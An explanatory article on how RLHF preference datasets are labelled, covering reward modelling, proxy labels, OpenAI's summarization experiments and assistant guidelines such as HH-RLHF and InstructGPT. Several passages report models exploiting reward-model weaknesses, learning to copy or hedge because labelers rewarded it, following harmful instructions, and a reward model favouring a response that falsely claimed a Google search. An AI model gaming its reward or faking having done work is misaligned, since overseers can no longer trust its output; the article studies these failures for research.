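# How RLHF Preference Datasets Are Annotated, and Which Avoid Proxy Labels

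## What a preference label records and when it is a proxy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Before RLHF, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It becomes fluent and gains a lot of knowledge, but it isn't yet a good assistant because it tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful or biased material. In RLHF, people compare answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the sort they preferred. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF as currently the dominant method for aligning language models with human goals and values.

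A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and labels marking which response is better. Annotators, also called labelers, compare the responses, and each judgment they record is a label. Two datasets can have the same format while their labels record quite different things.

### The three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of RLHF that later projects typically follow, as used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The researchers first trained the model to imitate answers that people had written. The next three steps are the relevant ones here.

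1. Collect labels. A team of about 40 contractors ranked the model's responses to a prompt, between four and nine at a time. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each pair with a winner and a loser.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Training adjusts it until the responses people preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
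3. Train the policy against the reward model. The policy is the language model itself. It writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

In step three, the reward model scores responses in place of human annotators, but it is an imperfect substitute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that an unconstrained policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses, so developers usually penalize drifting. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It needs the same labels, so their faults affect it too.

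Small faults in labelling can matter a lot. If annotators happen to favour some habit in the responses, the reward model learns to score it highly and then rewards the policy for it across many prompts. In one early summarization project, the habit was copying sentences from the source.

### From choices to scores

Step two needs a rule that links a number to a choice, usually the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this model to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from the choices of people who watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The paper compares the model to chess's Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

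Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The model is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. With no difference, the probability is 50%. With a difference of 1, e^−1 is 0.368, and 1/1.368 gives 73%. With a difference of 2, e^−2 is 0.135, and 1/1.135 gives 88%. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves every prediction the same because only the difference matters, so a reward of 3.7 is meaningful only when compared with another response's reward.

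In training, the penalty for each labelled pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scores A 2 points higher than B, the penalty is 0.13 when the annotator chose A and 2.13 when the annotator chose B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together. Over many thousands of pairs, this process produces the set of scores that best accounts for the choices.

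The formula assumes that people almost never pick the worse response once the gap is large enough. Christiano and colleagues doubted this because people make mistakes at any gap, so they assumed that 10% of answers were random, which caps any predicted probability at 95%. They counted a tie as half a vote for each response and discarded pairs that the annotator couldn't compare. These are decisions about what an answer means, and they aren't visible in the finished reward model.

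The formula also does not include the question the annotators answered. The reward will track accuracy, as far as the model can detect it, if they chose the more accurate response, or length if they mostly chose the longer one.

### The parts of an annotation scheme

The question, and everything else about how the labels came to be, belongs to the annotation scheme. An invented example shows the parts. The prompt is "At what temperature does water boil on top of Mount Everest?" Response A is one sentence: about 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of what it is at sea level. Response B is four friendly paragraphs on pressure and cooking at altitude, and it gives the figure as 85 °C, which is wrong. A scheme for this pair has to settle:

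- who judges: three paid contractors who have passed a screening test;
- what they see: the prompt and both responses in random order, without the names of the models, and with permission to search the web;
- the criteria: accuracy first, then completeness, then tone;
- the answer scale: five points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle;
- how the answers combine: the side with more votes wins.

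Suppose two contractors look the figure up and mark A as better, while the third marks B as slightly better without checking. A wins by two votes to one, so the dataset stores the prompt with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. It doesn't record the dissenting vote or how strongly each contractor preferred their choice.

If annotators were instead asked only "Which do you prefer?" and had no web search, B might well win, because it is longer and warmer and 85 °C sounds plausible. The stored record would still have the same three fields.

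Coyne's list of design decisions is similar to this one but adds validation, which means checking the labels, for example by measuring how often annotators agree with each other or with answers the designers wrote. Coyne also finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons for these choices, or none, so anyone auditing a dataset should expect to have to work out some of the reasons themselves.

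### Applying a standard or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two broad kinds of instructions to annotators. Prescriptive instructions set out one belief for annotators to apply, and descriptive instructions ask annotators to report their own beliefs. A company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people differ over what counts as hateful needs descriptive ones.

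To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had 60 crowd workers in the UK mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, in three groups of 20:

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with a one-sentence definition | 73% | 0.15 |

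Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. As the last row shows, a short definition left people about as divided as no definition, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. The posts were hard cases on which earlier annotators had split two to one, and the task was a yes-or-no label rather than a choice between two chatbot answers, so the gap may be a different size for preference data. Still, a preference dataset that defines "helpful" in one line has probably collected annotators' own opinions about helpfulness. Even a kappa of 0.78 shows only that people followed the guidelines, which could themselves be bad.

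The two kinds of instruction call for opposite treatment of disagreement. Under prescriptive instructions, a split vote means that an annotator made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and the designers should fix it. Under descriptive instructions, the split is itself a result, and taking the majority vote discards it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, wanted to capture differences in taste across five countries, so they collected choices from at least ten people on each of more than 2,500 of their response sets. Röttger and colleagues warn against building datasets without choosing either approach, because such datasets neither survey a range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently, and their use is unclear.

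*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) sorts alignment datasets by whether they name the quality being judged and whether they define it. OpenAI's summarization researchers asked a very general question, which summary was best, but explained at length what a good summary does. Anthropic's researchers named helpfulness and harmlessness but mostly let crowd workers decide what the words meant.

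### Five sources of labels

Public preference datasets draw on five sources of labels. Here is what each might yield for the Everest pair:

| Source of the label | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A person applying stated criteria | A contractor under orders to put accuracy first looks up the figure and picks A | Direct judgement |
| A person applying their own unstated criteria | A volunteer who hears only "Which is better?" picks B | Direct judgement |
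| Behaviour recorded for another purpose | B appeared as a forum comment and drew more upvotes than A | Proxy label |
| An AI judge | A language model, prompted to score both, gives B the higher mark | Proxy label |
| A computed score | A program counts the words each response shares with a reference answer | Proxy label |

A label is a direct judgement if it records a person's answer to a question about the quality the dataset is meant to measure. The labels in the first two rows are both direct judgements. The volunteer picked the wrong answer, so the contractor's label is more accurate, but the volunteer's label is still direct because the volunteer read both responses and said which was better.

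Forum users who upvote a comment haven't been asked a question about it, and they may upvote it because it is funny. Kirk and colleagues point out that the documentation of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset equates Reddit upvotes with "helpfulness", though the voters had no definition of what to look for. With an AI judge, a model answers the question instead of a person. In *AIR* (2025), for example, language models scored the responses from 0 to 9. A computed score can be assigned without anyone reading the responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes asking a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then asking again without that requirement. The first poem becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected one.

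Proxies can still be useful. For an arithmetic problem with one right answer, a program that checks the answer will probably be more accurate than a tired contractor. But a proxy needs a separate argument that it tracks the judgement it replaces, and that argument must still hold after a policy has been trained against the proxy. At a minimum, according to the textbook *Natural Language Processing* (2026), nobody should describe automatically collected or model-generated preferences as verified human judgements.

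Labels from human annotators can also be proxies. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labelers whether a response was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text, and instead asked narrower ones, such as whether the response denigrates a protected class. They call these "proxy criteria". The labels are direct judgements of denigration but proxies for harm, so whether a label is a proxy depends on the claim it is used to support.

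Writers on RLHF also use "proxy" more loosely. Lambert calls preference data a proxy signal because no one can write human values down as a formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward model a proxy trained from comparisons. Both descriptions apply to every RLHF project, even one with flawless human labels. A proxy label adds another substitution earlier, in the label itself.

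### Why a direct preference is only evidence

Designers ultimately want alignment quality, meaning how well a response meets the standard they intend, such as being helpful, honest and harmless. A direct preference is evidence of that quality, but it can mislead. Lambert notes that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every response to a prompt may be wrong. Annotators also can't choose a response they aren't shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss and would like an answer that draws on religious faith. If the model offers only secular condolences, the label can't record that wish.

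Annotators also make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common errors: preferring longer answers because they look more helpful, and preferring fluent answers that are wrong. Annotators are also usually judging on someone else's behalf. The InstructGPT labelers hadn't written most of the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted. Two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, yet each comparison usually had only one labeler. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of a particular group of paid workers following the researchers' instructions.

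Then there is the wording. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking each of them the same thing twice won't expose the problem, since all three can be perfectly consistent. (Some people aren't consistent, because they make up a preference on the spot.)

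The same authors still think a preference label is a reasonable measurement when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. Many comparisons with a clear gap in quality plausibly meet these conditions. The Everest pair does if the contractors know that accuracy comes first and can look up the figure. Two replies to someone in mourning are a much harder case, even with the same contractors and the same five-point scale.

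## Extractive summaries: how a labelling shortcut taught models to copy

In 2019, a team at OpenAI trained a language model to summarize text by asking people which summaries were best. The model learned to copy sentences from the source, and the labelers preferred these copies even to summaries written by people. The researchers thought the labelers were wrong. Every label in the project was a direct human judgement, which suggests that asking people to choose is not enough to ensure good labels.

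*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) calls the resulting models "smart copiers". They wrote extractive summaries, which consist of sentences copied from the source, rather than abstractive summaries, which restate the content in new words.

### The 2019 labelling task

The researchers used two public datasets. TL;DR (short for "too long; didn't read") pairs Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters, and CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with summaries from the news sites. Researchers usually compare a model's output with these existing summaries, called reference summaries.

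The policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labelers working through Scale AI read a post or article with four summaries and picked the best summary. The main models used 60,000 such choices.

The short instructions said that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own. A bad one includes information that isn't in the text or, for news, quotations that don't appear there word for word. Ziegler and colleagues never told labelers to penalize copying, though they write that they did tell them to penalize redundancy. The instructions in their appendix don't mention redundancy, but the researchers may have conveyed it through the 100 or so example comparisons they sent to Scale.

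A choice among four summaries needs a slightly longer formula than the one for pairs:

P(labeler picks summary b) = e^r(b) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4))

If one summary has a reward of 2 and the other three have 0, the model predicts a 71% chance (7.39/10.39) that the labeler will pick the summary with the higher reward. With only two summaries, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The team collected labels online, with labelers judging summaries from the policy while it was still training. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during this process, and labels typically had to come back within about half an hour. Collecting labels this way made it hard to check the labelers' work. Scale mixed in test questions on which its trusted labelers had already agreed, but those questions used summaries from the original GPT-2. As the policy changed, the test questions looked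 less and less like the real ones. By the time Scale spotted a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's answers.

### What the models learned

The table compares the model trained only with RLHF to five alternatives. "Supervised" is GPT-2 trained to imitate the reference summaries. Lead-3 is a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source. ROUGE is an automatic score for overlap with the reference summary. Each cell gives the TL;DR figure, then the CNN/Daily Mail figure.

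| Source of the summary | Sentences copied whole | Accurate summaries out of 30 | Average ROUGE | Labelers preferred the RLHF model to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF model | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | 11.2 / 28.7 | – |
| Supervised, then RLHF | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 12.5 / 31.6 | 80% / 74% |
| Supervised only | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 11.9 / 31.1 | 97% / 80% |
| GPT-2 with neither | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 10.6 / 20.6 | 96% / 91% |
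| Lead-3 | all | not checked | 11.8 / 31.6 | 45% / 40% |
| Reference summaries | 1% / 3% | not checked | – | 96% / 84% |

For the last column, three labelers compared summaries of each of 1,024 articles, and the majority decided. They preferred the RLHF model to the human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they slightly preferred lead-3, a rule that needs no model, to the RLHF model trained on 60,000 labels.

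The RLHF model copied selectively. On CNN/Daily Mail, it opened with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but the rate fell to 1.4% for articles with a colon near the start, such as "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown". On TL;DR, it almost never copied an opening "hi" or "hello". GPT-2 already skipped these openings before it was trained on any labels, so the reward model probably doesn't explain the selectivity.

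The same workforce labelled the training data and judged the final models, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". A high win rate shows that the policy learned what these labellers choose, but the policy would have scored just as well if they had chosen badly.

### Two explanations for the copying

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied a sentence before any training, and when it did, the summary was true. Labelers looking for invented facts picked those summaries, and training made copying more common. The accuracy counts fit this explanation well. When they checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model had made only supported statements in 26 and 29 of them. The models that paraphrased did much worse, often swapping names or fusing unrelated sentences. On this explanation, the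 labelers roughly followed their instructions, which were incomplete.

But a person who wrote a decent reference summary should also have been accurate, and labelers rejected the references by a huge margin. The second explanation is that labelers took a shortcut, since they could check for copied text in a few seconds but had to read the whole post to check a summary's facts. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." In the post, OpenAI disagrees with the labelers and finds the references accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

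The agreement figures also suggest that labelers and researchers were judging different things. Two authors picked the same TL;DR summary out of four 61% of the time, but an author and a labeler did so only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on which part of the paper is correct. Random picking would give 25%. The main text reports 46%, but the appendix reports 38% and lists 46% as the rate between two labelers. The appendix is probably right, since the main text's author-labeler figure for a second task also matches the appendix row for pairs of labelers.

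The shortcut is still an inference, because the paper includes no observations of labelers at work or interviews with them. Length may also have contributed. The model's summaries were 55 to 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, while many Reddit posters write much shorter ones, and the paper reports no adjustment for this. The paper's two explanations could easily both be true, with some labelers reading carefully for invented facts and others just looking for familiar sentences.

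If the shortcut was common, the distinction between direct judgements and proxies is less clear. The researchers asked the right people a direct question about quality, but some labelers instead answered an easier one, whether the summary was copied. The stored record would not show the switch, because the labeler still clicks on one of four summaries.

### ROUGE and reference summaries as proxies

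The obvious alternative to human labels was ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the reference, ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The averages in the table combine all three.

Suppose the reference is "Bad weather has grounded the solar plane in China". The false summary "Bad weather has grounded the solar plane in Chile" shares eight of the reference's nine words, while the accurate summary "The solar plane has been stuck in China by storms" shares six. A program that scores summaries by counting shared words would give the false one a higher score.

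The 2019 models ranked quite differently by ROUGE than by labeler preference. The model with supervised training followed by RLHF had the highest average ROUGE on both datasets, though on news it beat lead-3 by only 0.05 points. The model trained with RLHF alone came fourth on both. The labelers preferred lead-3 and the RLHF-only model to everything else. Choosing by ROUGE would have meant a model that was accurate on 11 of 30 Reddit posts, and choosing by the labelers' votes would have meant one that copied its summaries from the source text. Neither seems like what anyone wanted, although for most purposes a model that copies accurately is probably better.

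Researchers already had reason to distrust ROUGE. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) found a low correlation between ROUGE and crowd workers' ratings of summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, and *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) also reported a weak correlation on that dataset. Part of the problem is that ROUGE treats the reference summary as the right answer, so a bad reference lowers the scores of good summaries. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) found that reference-based scores track human judgement better on the qualities where the references are good. On XSUM, another news dataset, the references were so poor in faithfulness and relevance that the scores carried almost no information about either.

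*References Matter* (2025) found that such scores correlated weakly or not at all with human judgements of individual summaries, and that the correlations were lower for summaries by large language models than for those by older systems. Adding more references helped only with the older systems. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) works around the problem by replacing the dataset's references with summaries written by a large language model. This may well improve the score, but the score is still a proxy, and it now depends on the kind of summary that model tends to write.

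In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the follow-up to the 2019 experiment, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also tested ROUGE as a training target. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs from their supervised models and about 50% of pairs from their RLHF model, which is no better than chance. They also had a model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As the number of candidates rose, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when a reward model trained on human choices picked the summary.

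### How the 2020 project collected its labels

Stiennon and colleagues kept the basic method and rebuilt the labelling. They hired about 80 contractors and, according to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, paid them by the hour however many summaries they judged. That removes the most obvious reason to rush. The process became stricter as the project went on, but it generally ran like this:

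1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers, argued through their disagreements and only then drafted the instructions.
2. New labelers did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. On some of them they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with them.
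3. For each real comparison, the labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. A confusing summary is easy to forgive once the reader knows the story, so this step catches ambiguity that a labeler would otherwise miss.
4. The labeler then read the post and marked a nine-point scale, running from confidence that summary A was better to confidence that B was.
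5. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement, showed labelers where they had differed, and fired the weakest performers. They also ran a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls.
6. Labels arrived in large batches. The researchers retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, trained a policy against it, and then sent out the next batch, so there was time to check the labels before using them.

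Step 3 also makes the 2019 shortcut harder to use, because a labeler who can't see the post can't tell whether a sentence comes from it. Labelers can use the shortcut again at step 4, but by then they have already had to think about what each summary means.

The reward model used the nine-point answers only to learn which summary the labeler preferred. Leaving out low-confidence labels made it less accurate, and dropping the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The researchers did use confidence to select cleaner pairs for choosing between reward models.

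The new instructions listed six qualities, with the more important ones generally nearer the top:

- essence: whether the summary represents the post well;
- clarity: whether it is easy to read;
- accuracy: whether its information matches the post;
- purpose: whether it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice;
- concision: whether it is short and to the point;
- style: whether it sounds like the post.

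None of these forbids copying, and the last one slightly favours it. But accuracy is now third instead of nearly the whole test, and a copied sentence that misses the point of the post fails on essence. The researchers also told labelers that there were no hard rules for trading one quality against another, and that they would learn how to do it through practice and feedback. So someone who reuses the written instructions without the training reuses only part of the scheme.

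For evaluation, labelers separately rated single summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. One Reddit poster asked how to read a relationship after three dates. A summary that copied the post's first two sentences got 7 for accuracy and coherence, but 1 for coverage and overall quality. Asking only which summary was best would not have shown that the problem with blind copying was coverage. The scale also limited accuracy to 5 for any summary containing something absent from the post, however small.

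### Whether the new labels were better

The project released 64,832 comparisons of TL;DR summaries. On the subset where researchers had done the most labelling, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Across all the training data, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, since picking at random gives 50% agreement with two summaries and 25% with four. A rough correction is to express each figure as a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. On that scale, agreement among the researchers hardly changes, from 48% in 2019 to 46% in 2020, while agreement between labelers and researchers rises from 17% (using the appendix's figure) to 54%. The task was about as subjective as before, but labelers had learned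 to apply the researchers' standard.

Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by counting how many of a summary's neighbouring word pairs also appear, in the same order, in the post. On Reddit posts, the figure was 49% for the larger supervised model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, and 46% after RLHF. With the smaller model of 1.3 billion parameters it rose from 49% to 53%. So RLHF no longer pushed models strongly towards copying. (The 71% from 2019 counted whole sentences, so it belongs to a different scale.)

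They then asked how well copying predicts people's choices. Take two summaries by the same model and guess that the person will prefer the one that copies more:

| Summaries compared | Person choosing | Guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, smaller supervised model | Researcher | 62% |
| TL;DR, smaller supervised model | Labeler | 58% |
| TL;DR, larger supervised model | Labeler | 56% |
| TL;DR, larger RLHF model | Labeler | 53% |
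| CNN/Daily Mail, larger supervised model | Labeler | 50% |

The labelers still leaned slightly towards copied text in the Reddit summaries, but the researchers did so at least as much. This would be expected if copied phrases are a bit more likely to be accurate and both groups care about accuracy. A labeler who simply picked the copied text would produce figures far above 58%.

The new labels did reward length, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. Labelers preferred the larger model's summaries to the reference summaries about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for length. The researchers had anticipated this risk and kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens, so that the lengths would overlap enough for the adjustment to work.

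Another objection to the 70% is that the same labelers apparently supplied the training labels and judged the results, as the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in the comments on the LessWrong post *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020). A model tuned to someone's choices will please that person more than a model that never saw those choices, a problem Ziegler and colleagues had already admitted to. The labelers' high agreement with researchers is a decent reply, because it means the labelers had at least the taste the researchers intended, but it doesn't show whether other readers would share that taste.

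The TL;DR reference summaries aren't very hard to beat. Labelers gave them a perfect overall score only 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the larger RLHF model. The references are still a standard baseline, though. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of the 2020 project, reports how often its models' summaries beat the references, as judged by the language model GPT-3.5.

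### Why no single change gets the credit

Stiennon and colleagues changed nearly everything at once: the workforce, pay, training, instructions and answer scale. They also switched to batches, used larger models and started RLHF from a supervised model. We therefore can't tell which changes worked, which would be useful to know because some cost far more than others.

The drop in copying could plausibly be due to the supervised start rather than the labels. In 2019, the model that had supervised training before RLHF copied only 6% of its sentences on TL;DR, even though its labels came from the same process as those of the model that copied 71%. A team that changed only the starting point might have removed most of the copying without noticing that its labelers were taking shortcuts.

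The results for lead-3, which involves no model training, are separate evidence that the labels improved. In 2019 labelers preferred lead-3 to the TL;DR references 97% of the time, but in 2020 simple copying baselines did poorly on TL;DR. The 2020 team had removed some of the worst references, which would explain part of the reversal but probably not all of it. These results don't separate the effect of hourly pay from the effects of labeler training and clearer criteria.

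### When the copied summary is better

In 2020, lead-3 again scored higher than the reference summaries on news articles. Despite their training, the new labelers gave it an average of 6.23 out of 7 on CNN/Daily Mail, against 5.54 for the references. Lead-3 summaries were about 50% longer, but after adjusting for length they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68.

The researchers suspected an error and checked a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of them, the labeler had scored lead-3, the article's first three sentences, at least three points higher than the reference summary. The reference left out a key point of the article in 13 of those 20 cases and added information that the article didn't contain in 10. The likely cause is that the references are highlights from the news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline. For example, one article was about a technology company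 that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference includes the detail that the robots are made of old car parts and have cameras for heads, but it leaves out the company and the event. Lead-3 covers both, and the labeler gave it 7 and the reference 3.

Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers' judgements were reasonable. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 blog post, which shares several authors with the later paper and called the references in both datasets accurate and better than the copies. The later check is more convincing because Stiennon and colleagues examined specific cases, though mainly those where the references did worst. So the 2019 labelers may have been partly right about the news articles. The argument against them rests mainly on the Reddit posts, which often open with background and end with the question.

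A preference for copied text is therefore a reason for an auditor to look closer, not proof of a bad label. The only way to tell a shortcut from a sound judgement is to read the source, both summaries and the labeler's explanation, as the researchers did here.

### Guidelines for summarizing books

A year later, OpenAI applied the same approach to whole novels, with guidelines that addressed two of the earlier gaps. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), a model summarized short passages, then summarized the summaries, and so on up to the full book. The three main criteria in the guidelines were coverage, accuracy and coherence. A fourth, abstraction, was that a summary should describe larger arcs and themes where possible instead of listing events. It applied mostly to the later stages, and labelers decided how much weight to give it.

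To account for length, Wu and colleagues asked labelers to judge how well each summary used the length it had. If summary A has 100 tokens and summary B has 200, the labeler should say which made better use of its tokens. They report that length then had no significant effect on judged quality.

Abstraction was harder for the model. Labelers reported that it still tended to stick to specific events, and its full-book summaries often read like lists of them. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out that he had been president.

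## Writing the criteria for a general assistant

A labeler can check a summary against its source, and OpenAI's six qualities of a good summary fit on one page. But a general assistant gets requests for poems, bug fixes and advice about a new dog, and what makes a good answer differs greatly among them. Teams building preference datasets for assistants have dealt with this very differently. Anthropic mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" means, while NVIDIA's latest guidelines define every point on five rating scales and specify how far apart two scores should be before one response counts as "much better".

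### Leaving "helpful" to the annotator

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the loosest of the main schemes. Its dataset, HH-RLHF, has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the helpfulness part, a crowdworker chatted with one of Anthropic's models and could ask for help with any text-only task. At each turn the model offered two responses, and the worker continued the conversation from the one they picked as "more helpful and honest". A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, and the helpfulness part has about 118,000.

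The researchers wanted to test training techniques and deliberately didn't define helpfulness. They argue that human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. This is a decent argument against writing rules. They also hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They kept the workers who wrote well and had interesting conversations, guessing that they would also be better judges. They didn't select for agreement, and when they later compared labels, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

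The workers did get some guidance, though. The interface linked to a page of longer instructions, which told them that the assistant should help in the way a friend or an expert would, stay polite, avoid chatter and politely refuse anything highly inappropriate. The page also had worked examples. In one, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs:

- A reply that quotes $317 for 8 October is "terrible", because the model can't know that.
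- A reply that it can't search the internet, and so can't help, is good.
- A reply that it can't look up prices but would expect a few hundred dollars, given a distance of roughly 2,000 miles, is better still.

(Dallas and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, so the answer that the instructions hold up as correct contains a factual error.)

OpenAssistant is almost as open about what makes one reply better than another. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote the prompts and most of the replies. In the ranking task, volunteers put two or more replies to the same message in order of preference. The guidelines described the desired replies as polite, helpful, concise, friendly and safety-aware.

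In a separate task, volunteers labelled individual messages. The released data has scores for quality, creativity, humor, helpfulness, violence and rudeness, plus yes-or-no labels for problems such as hate speech and personal information. None of these labels is for accuracy, so someone using the dataset can easily filter out rude replies but can filter out false ones only to the extent that volunteers marked them down on quality or helpfulness.

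### Ranking helpfulness against truth and harm

OpenAI hasn't released the preference data behind InstructGPT, but Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt of their labeling instructions, which define three criteria and give examples of each. A helpful response follows the user's intention, so it answers the question the person meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful response doesn't invent details or mislead. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it should point out that she didn't. A harmless response avoids physical, psychological, and social harm to people, damage to property or the environment, and bad real-world advice.

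These criteria often conflict, and the excerpt is most useful on what to do then:

1. For most tasks, the labeler should prefer the more truthful and harmless response to the more helpful one.
2. The more helpful response wins if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't in a high-stakes area such as medical advice or loan applications. All three conditions have to hold.
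3. If two responses are about equally helpful but are untruthful or harmful in different ways, the labeler ranks lower the one more likely to hurt the end user. If that isn't clear from the task, they tie.
4. In borderline cases, the labeler asks which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

However, these are the instructions for the final evaluation. When labelers produced the training data, they put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, which is nearly the opposite order. Ouyang and colleagues explain that doing otherwise would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, and they left that for later work. Anyone who copies the published text for a new dataset is therefore using criteria that didn't produce InstructGPT's training labels.

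The training order probably affected how the models handled harmful instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say the models' greatest limitation is perhaps that they usually follow an instruction even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

A well-meant criterion can also backfire. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that labelers had rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to reward it too. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible.

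InstructGPT also accepted false premises too readily. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers attribute this to how few training prompts contained false premises. A criterion has little effect on a type of prompt that labelers rarely see.

Coyne objects that "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves unclear whether labelers should apply company policy, their own views or the community's. All 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. But this is weak evidence that they applied the same standard, because each could have understood the instructions slightly differently.

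### Getting annotators to check facts

In its longer instructions, Anthropic told workers to fact-check specific claims and to be very careful not to reward falsehoods. Yet Bai and colleagues write that they didn't expect much fact-checking, and that workers often preferred responses with broken web links. Testing a link takes a few seconds, but about 80% of the data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who earned a fixed amount per task and so had a reason to hurry. An auditor who read only the instructions would overestimate how much HH-RLHF's labels favor truthful responses.

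The resulting reward model chose the better response 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But the three pairs it got confidently wrong were all failures of honesty. In the worst of them, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response admits that it doesn't know. The other claims to have done a Google search and explains the system in detail, but says there are 270 electors in total, when there are 538 and 270 is the number needed to win. The reward model strongly preferred the detailed answer. Bai and colleagues point out that people wrote both responses, whereas the reward model had trained only on text by models. That may be the reason, but labels from people who rarely check facts would tend to produce the same mistake.

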